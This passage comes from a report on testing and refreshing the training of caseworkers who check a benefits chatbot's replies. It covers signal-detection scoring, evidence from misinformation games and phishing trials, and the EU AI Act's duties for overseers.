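| Misattribution | Show the cited paragraph beside the claim | How to decide whether the paragraph supports the claim |
| Outdated knowledge | Show the date of each figure and the current version | Which version applies to this client |
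| Reasoning slip | Separate the facts from the steps and recalculate sums | How to tell whether the conclusion follows |

No trial has tested this division as a whole. The automatic lookup is the safest place to start. It needs no judgement from the caseworker, and Rao and colleagues have already shown with their link checker that software can remove most dead links. The course could then spend less time on searching for paragraphs and more on reading them.

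## Testing whether the training worked and when to repeat it

After a course, an office will want to know whether its caseworkers catch more errors without rejecting more correct replies. Asking them is a poor way to find out. In Lai and colleagues' experiment, the tutorial that trainees most often called useful had not measurably improved their accuracy. The office needs to give caseworkers a test that includes plenty of correct replies, and give the same test to some people who have not taken the course.

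### Setting up the test

1. Collect replies that the chatbot really wrote. Have someone who knows the rules decide which are wrong and what kind of error each wrong one contains.
2. Divide the replies into three sets of similar difficulty, and keep all of them out of the course.
3. Choose by lot who takes the course now. The others form the control group and take it later.
4. Test both groups just before the course and just after it, with a different set each time. Rotate the sets, so that each serves equally often as the first, second and third test.
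5. For every reply, record whether the person flags it, which kind of error she suspects, which kind she names after checking, and what she finally does with the reply.
6. Test both groups again with the remaining set some months later, before the control group takes the course.

The replies have to be new because trainees may remember the answers to old ones. The control group shows how much scores rise just because people take a test twice or because one set of replies was easier. People in this group also need a page defining the four kinds of error, since otherwise they couldn't answer the naming question. We can then use the naming scores to compare the course with one page of definitions, which is a fair comparison because the page takes almost no effort to provide.

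Recording separately whether a trainee flags an error, names it correctly and stops the reply shows where she has trouble. Suppose she flags 14 of 20 wrong replies, names nine of the errors correctly and stops 11 of the replies from reaching a client. She didn't flag six of the wrong replies, so she may need more practice at noticing errors. She flagged three others but approved them anyway, perhaps because the check misled her or overriding them took too much effort.

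### Two courses with the same catch rate

Suppose each set contains 20 wrong replies and 80 correct ones, and the office tries two courses. The table shows typical trainee results before training and after each course.

| | Before training | Group A, after | Group B, after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong replies flagged, out of 20 | 8 | 14 | 14 |
| Correct replies flagged, out of 80 | 8 | 27 | 8 |
| Catch rate | 40% | 70% | 70% |
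| False-alarm rate | 10% | 34% | 10% |
| d′ (ability to tell wrong from correct) | 1.03 | 0.94 | 1.81 |
| c (lower means more suspicion) | 0.77 | −0.05 | 0.38 |
| Replies judged correctly, out of 100 | 80 | 67 | 86 |

For group B, d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.10) = 0.524 + 1.282 ≈ 1.81. For group A, d′ = z(0.70) − z(0.3375) = 0.524 + 0.419 ≈ 0.94.

Both courses raised the catch rate from 40% to 70%, but only group B learned to tell errors from correct replies. Group A's trainee caught 14 errors and raised 27 false alarms. Someone who had learned nothing and just flagged more replies would catch 14 or 15 errors with that many false alarms.

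Simpler scores can mislead. Subtracting the false-alarm rate from the catch rate gives 30 points before training and 36 for group A, which looks like progress. The share of replies judged correctly does show group A's problem, but it overstates the untrained caseworker's skill, because her 80% is the same score she would have got by approving every reply.

Group B's c also fell, although its false alarms didn't rise. The formula measures c from the midpoint between the average correct reply and the average wrong one, and that midpoint moves as the trainee gets better at telling them apart. Reading c together with the false-alarm rate is therefore safer.

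One trainee's result is very uncertain, even after 100 replies. If the figures came from one person in each group, the 95% interval for d′ would be about 0.3 to 1.6 for A and 1.1 to 2.5 for B. The office should judge the course by comparing group averages and be cautious about certifying or failing anyone on a single test.

### Scores for each kind of error

If the 20 wrong replies are split evenly, a trainee sees only five errors of each kind. If she catches three of five fabrications, her catch rate is 60%, but the 95% interval runs from roughly 15% to 95%, so she might miss most fabrications or hardly any. Catching 12 of 20 would still leave an interval of 36% to 81%, and a test with 20 errors of each kind would need 400 replies to keep the same share of correct ones.

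Pooling the results of many trainees solves much of this problem. If 20 trainees each see five fabrications and together catch 60 of the 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. The trainees should see different fabrications, though, because if all 20 see the same five, the result mostly reflects those five errors.

The pooled results can go into a table comparing the true kind of each error with the kind trainees named. This example uses invented figures for 20 trainees from group B and shows the kind they suspected before checking. Each row adds up to 100%.

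| True kind | Called fabrication | Called misattribution | Called outdated | Called reasoning slip | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | **62%** | 22% | 2% | 0% | 14% |
| Misattribution | 24% | **34%** | 5% | 3% | 34% |
| Outdated knowledge | 3% | 5% | **50%** | 2% | 40% |
| Reasoning slip | 1% | 5% | 22% | **40%** | 32% |
| Correct reply | 2% | 3% | 4% | 1% | 90% |

The last column shows that trainees missed 40% of the outdated replies but only 14% of the fabrications, so the next course should spend more time on dates.

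Correct names are in bold. Trainees flagged 280 of the 400 errors and named 186 of those correctly, or 66%. Someone choosing among the four names at random would be right about 25% of the time.

The other figures in each row show which kinds of error trainees confuse. They often mixed up fabrication and misattribution, which does little harm because the caseworker checks the cited paragraph in either case. Labeling a reasoning slip as outdated information is worse, because the caseworker will then look up the current rule, which won't reveal the slip.

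Each column shows how often the trainees were right when they gave a reply that label. They called 143 replies outdated, of which 50 were outdated, 29 contained another error and 64 were correct. Because the trainees saw 1,600 correct replies and only 100 errors of each kind, even small percentages in the bottom row represent many replies. A trainee who called every reply a fabrication would have a perfect fabrication row, but the fabrication column would show that most of those replies were not fabrications.

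The office can make a second table from the names trainees gave after checking. It should contain more correct names than the first, because labellers agree much more once they can see the right version. If it doesn't, the trainees probably don't understand the definitions.

### Other ways to measure success

Researchers have judged training by several other measures, and one can improve while another doesn't. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of research on when people follow AI advice, found three common ways of defining reliance and clear gaps in how researchers measure it in applied settings. "Better reliance" may therefore mean different things in different studies.

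| Yardstick | What can improve it without better overriding |
|---|---|
| Quiz about how models fail | Remembering the lesson |
| Predicting which questions the model will get wrong | Remembering a list of weak topics |
| Accuracy of person and model together | A better model, or more referrals |
| Following the AI when it is right | Following the AI more often in general |

Quiz scores are the easiest measure to collect, but quizzes are the least like the work overseers do. For example, some of the high-school students in Li and colleagues' study could explain invented citations but still submitted them.

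Predicting a model's failures is closer to an overseer's job, but it still differs from overriding the model when it fails. Rules helped the 20 participants in Stringham and colleagues' study predict a model's failures, but the same rules had not made people more accurate when working with the model in Mozannar and colleagues' earlier experiment.

Override decisions can improve without making final answers more accurate. Suppose the typical trainee replaces every reply she rejects with a wrong answer of her own, so that only the correct replies she accepts end up right. She accepts 72 correct replies both before training and after group B's course, so the accuracy of person and model together stays at 72% even though her d′ rises from 1.03 to 1.81. Conversely, if a new model gets 90 replies right instead of 80 and she overrides as she did before training, accuracy rises to 81% without any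 change in her skill.

Referrals to a supervisor can hide the difference between the two courses. If the supervisor resolves every flagged reply correctly, groups A and B both reach 94% accuracy, but the trainee in group A refers 41 replies and the trainee in group B refers only 22. The office should therefore count referrals as well as correct answers.

Schemmer and colleagues' two measures of appropriate reliance, which *Knowing About Knowing* uses, require people to answer first and then see the AI's advice. They count only cases in which the two disagree and one of them is right:

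relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to the AI's right one ÷ all wrong first answers where the AI was right

relative self-reliance = right first answers kept ÷ all right first answers where the AI was wrong

Both measures are needed, because someone who always adopts the AI's answer scores 100% on the first and 0% on the second. They suit experts better than non-experts. Suppose the chatbot gets 20 cases wrong, and the caseworker, working alone, gets only four of them right. If she keeps three of those four answers after seeing the chatbot's, her relative self-reliance is 75%, but if she had kept only two, it would be 50%. The other 16 cases count towards neither measure, although most of what a non-expert overseer can do is recognize such errors and ask for help. Answering before she sees the chatbot's advice may also change how she treats it, so the score may not reflect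 her ordinary work.

An office that can run only one test should record override decisions on both wrong and correct replies. It can calculate d′, c and the number of referrals from those records.

### Games that teach people to spot misinformation

Researchers have argued for several years over whether inoculation games, a popular kind of training, improve discrimination or just raise suspicion. The games are meant to help people resist manipulation by first exposing them to a weak dose of it. In the online game Bad News, the player spends about 15 minutes as a creator of fake news, collecting followers with six techniques such as impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. Go Viral! is a five-minute version about COVID-19 with three techniques. Like a course on the four kinds of error, the games teach people to recognize named categories, although the categories are manipulation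 techniques rather than mistakes.

Most of the early experiments found that players believed fake news less after the game. Some also found that players believed true news less, and some left players' ratings of true news out of the main analysis or didn't report them. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed data from five papers to separate the two effects.

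Participants had rated news items on a seven-point scale, which allows a finer analysis than yes-or-no answers. The researchers treated each point on the scale as a dividing line between "true" and "fake", and calculated the shares of true and fake items that participants would have classified as true. Plotting these pairs of shares gives a curve, and the area under it (AUC) measures discrimination. An area of 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. Unlike d′, AUC doesn't depend on the assumption that impressions of true and fake items follow bell curves of equal width. The researchers measured suspicion with an index from −1 to 1, where higher numbers mean more readiness to call items fake.

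| Experiment | AUC, before → after | Suspicion, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Bad News, published 2020: players | 0.73 → 0.75 | 0.07 → 0.24 |
| Control group | 0.70 → 0.71 | 0.03 → 0.07 |
| Bad News, published 2021: players | 0.88 → 0.88 | −0.16 → 0.14 |
| Control group | 0.87 → 0.86 | −0.21 → −0.14 |
| Go Viral!, published 2021: players | 0.86 → 0.89 | 0.05 → 0.21 |
| Control group | 0.84 → 0.86 | 0.08 → 0.11 |

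Modirrousta-Galian and Higham found that suspicion rose significantly in seven of the eight groups of players they analysed, while discrimination improved significantly in only three. Only one of those three, the Go Viral! players in the table, had a control group in the reanalysis, and the control group improved almost as much. Another of the three consisted of 13,564 players who rated the same five items before and after the game, and only two of those items were true. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham concluded that the games did not improve discrimination when the true and fake items were comparable.

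They add that measured suspicion can rise either because people demand more evidence before they believe an item or because every item now seems less believable to them. Either change may also occur in a caseworker after a course. The test can't distinguish between them, and both lead her to flag more correct replies.

Graham, Skov and colleagues (2023) independently reached a similar result in *Mixed News about the Bad News Game*, in which four student teams repeated the 2020 experiment with 353 new participants. The original had used 18 false posts and only three true ones, too few to measure false alarms well, so the teams used 24 false posts and eight true ones. Playing Bad News lowered belief in false posts (Cohen's d = 0.58) and in true posts almost as much (0.51). Players' ability to tell false posts from true ones did not change. One of the four teams found a slightly larger drop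 for false posts, but the effect was barely significant and did not hold across the teams.

In defence of the games, the 2021 Go Viral! paper argued that the loss of belief in true news was small and varied, so it probably reflected the particular items rather than general scepticism. Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, a group that includes developers of Bad News, instead changed the training. Their paper, *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions*, reports that adding exercises with feedback to the games makes people better at telling misinformation from reliable news.

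The broadest reply is a larger reanalysis by Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, which combined 33 experiments with 37,025 people in total. They found that both games and videos consistently improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, calls this a direct rebuttal of the first reanalysis.

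Both sides could be partly right about discrimination, because a small improvement is harder to detect in an experiment with 50 or 100 players than in an analysis of 37,000 people. Their findings on suspicion are harder to reconcile. The larger analysis covers many more experiments, including videos, so particular games could still raise suspicion despite its average result. That analysis deserves more weight on whether such training can work in general. But an office can't assume its own short course will match the average, since several versions of these games raised suspicion far more clearly than they raised skill.

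The dispute also has implications for test design. Trainees can rate each reply from "certainly correct" to "certainly wrong" before they decide what to do with it, which takes a second and lets the office calculate an AUC as well as d′. A test that includes only three correct replies is hardly better than one with none, because a single false alarm changes the false-alarm rate by 33 percentage points.

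### Eight months of phishing emails

Tests right after a course show what people can do when they know someone is testing them. *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (Ho, Mirian and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of training against phishing emails, which try to trick people into clicking a harmful link or giving away a password. The trial measured what 19,789 employees of UC San Diego Health, a large healthcare organization, did during ordinary work over eight monthly rounds of simulated phishing.

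The organization randomly divided the employees into five groups. In four of them, anyone who clicked the link saw a training page. The page was either a text or a set of questions, and it was either general or about the email they had just fallen for. In the control group, anyone who clicked saw an ordinary error page.

Trained employees clicked on phishing emails 1.7 percentage points less often than the control group. The difference was statistically significant, but the choice of email mattered far more. Only 1.8% of recipients clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 30.8% clicked on one about vacation policy. Without a control group, an organization that sent the vacation email before training and the password email after it would have credited the training with the large drop in clicks.

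Low engagement probably explains part of the small effect. More than half of visits to a training page ended within ten seconds, and employees completed the training in only 24% of cases. Those who completed the question-and-answer version had 19% lower odds of clicking on later emails than those who received it but didn't finish. They may have been more careful to begin with, although employees who completed the text version showed no such benefit.

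The design also left most people untrained each month, because only those who clicked saw the lesson. By the end, 56% of employees had clicked at least once, including hundreds who had avoided the first seven emails. An office that gave extra lessons only to caseworkers who missed a planted error would have the same problem, because whether a person catches one error is a poor predictor of whether they will catch the next.

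The trial doesn't show whether the trained employees became more discerning, because it counted clicks on fake emails but not genuine emails that people wrongly ignored. This is like measuring a catch rate without a false-alarm rate. Ho and colleagues mention an earlier experiment by Lain and colleagues in which training worked no better than emails warning of consequences for future failures. Such emails contain no lesson, so they seem more likely to raise vigilance than skill.

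The evidence on how long the effects of training last is discouraging but incomplete. Every employee also had to complete a security course once a year. Those who had finished it within the past month clicked about as often as those who had finished it more than a year earlier. The course may have had no effect, or one that faded within weeks. A benefit that lasted undiminished for over a year would produce the same result, because every group had taken the course, but other research makes that unlikely. Ho and colleagues describe studies in which people scored better on security tests right after training but were back at their old level four to five months later. In one study the gain disappeared after a month.

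Checking replies is part of an overseer's job, whereas these employees were trying to get something else done when they read their email. A course for overseers might therefore have a larger effect. If the effect is no larger, a small office will struggle to detect it. Ho and colleagues calculated that they needed 2,095 people per group for a 90% chance of detecting a five-point difference in click rates. Caseworkers who each judge 100 replies provide much more information per person, but a pilot with a dozen of them could still detect only a large improvement.

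### When to repeat the training

Nobody seems to have measured how long people remember how to check a chatbot's replies, so an office has to measure this itself. It could retest a third of its trainees after one month, another third after three months and the rest after six. Each person then takes only one delayed test, and the results show roughly when skill begins to fall. The phishing research suggests that a year is too long to wait for the first retest.

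The catch rate can fall even when people remember the course. Suppose that group B's trainee is back to catching eight of 20 errors. If she also raises eight false alarms, her d′ has returned to 1.03 and she has lost what she learned, so she should practise the checks again. If she raises only two, her d′ is about 1.71, nearly as high as after the course. She can still tell wrong replies from correct ones but has become less suspicious, as people tend to when errors are rare. A short practice session with many errors, or more planted errors in her queue, would help her more than repeating the lessons.

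A change of model is another reason to test again. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) treats how often to test overseers, including after system updates and staff changes, as an open question. A reasonable first step is to put the old questions to the new chatbot and check a sample of its replies. If it makes the same kinds of mistake on the same topics, the course can stay as it is. If it makes them on different topics, caseworkers need an updated list of its weak topics, which takes minutes to teach. They need a new course only if the chatbot makes a kind of error they have not practised.

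The office may not know that the model has changed, because many products run on another company's model. Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026) warn in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* that an organization can struggle to oversee a system properly when companies further up the supply chain don't provide technical information. The office's purchase contract could require notice of updates. Asking the chatbot the same 50 questions every month would also reveal many changes.

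A better model's remaining errors may be rarer and harder to spot, so a caseworker's catch rate can fall even if she has forgotten nothing. To tell harder errors from forgotten skills, the office can set aside some of the old model's errors and mix them into the retest. If she catches the old errors as well as before but misses many of the new ones, the new errors are harder, and she needs practice with subtler cases. If she does badly on both, she has probably forgotten how to check.

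### What European law requires of overseers

The European Union's AI Act sets out duties concerning the competence of overseers in three places, but most of these duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) softened one of them and set new dates for the others. It entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The table shows the duties as of December 2026. A "provider" supplies an AI system, and a "deployer" uses one in its work.

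| Duty | Who has it | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Support staff in developing AI literacy (Article 4) | Providers and deployers of any AI system | Now |
| Build high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively (Article 14) | Providers | From 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring; from 2 August 2028 for AI covered by EU product-safety rules |
| Give oversight of high-risk systems to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support (Article 26) | Deployers | The same dates |

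Article 4, which has applied since February 2025, originally required organizations to ensure that their staff had a sufficient level of AI literacy. Since July 2026, organizations have only had to take measures to support its development, taking into account their staff's experience and how they will use the system. The new text explicitly exempts organizations from guaranteeing any particular level for any individual. Lawmakers cited the burden on smaller companies as one reason for the change.

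Article 14 comes closest to describing what an overseer should be able to do. The provider must supply a high-risk system so that overseers can understand its abilities and limits, interpret its output correctly, decide not to follow it, override it and stop it. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article doesn't require them to resist that bias, and it doesn't set a minimum catch rate or mention kinds of error.

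*Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness requirement will be hard to enforce. It also criticizes the Act for focusing on providers and so doing too little about two causes of the bias, the system's design and the setting in which people use it. For the caseworker, that setting includes the length of the queue and whether the manual is within reach.

The Act doesn't cover an American food-assistance office, but similar offices in Europe may have to comply if their systems help decide who receives benefits. High-risk systems in use before the new dates are generally exempt until their design changes significantly. But providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design doesn't change.

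Standards bodies are still working out how to check compliance. Langer and colleagues suggest that an auditor could use a checklist covering, for example, whether the overseer has had adequate training and knows about her tendency to trust AI too much. A checklist is cheap, but oversight that doesn't work may pass it. Alternatively, researchers could watch overseers at work and measure whether they detect wrong outputs and override them correctly. This gives real evidence but takes money and expertise. Langer and colleagues recommend starting with a checklist and adding a practical test where the answers are unclear. Group A would pass the checklist, since its trainees took a course and know that chatbots make mistakes. Only a test that included correct replies would show that they had become no better at finding mistakes.
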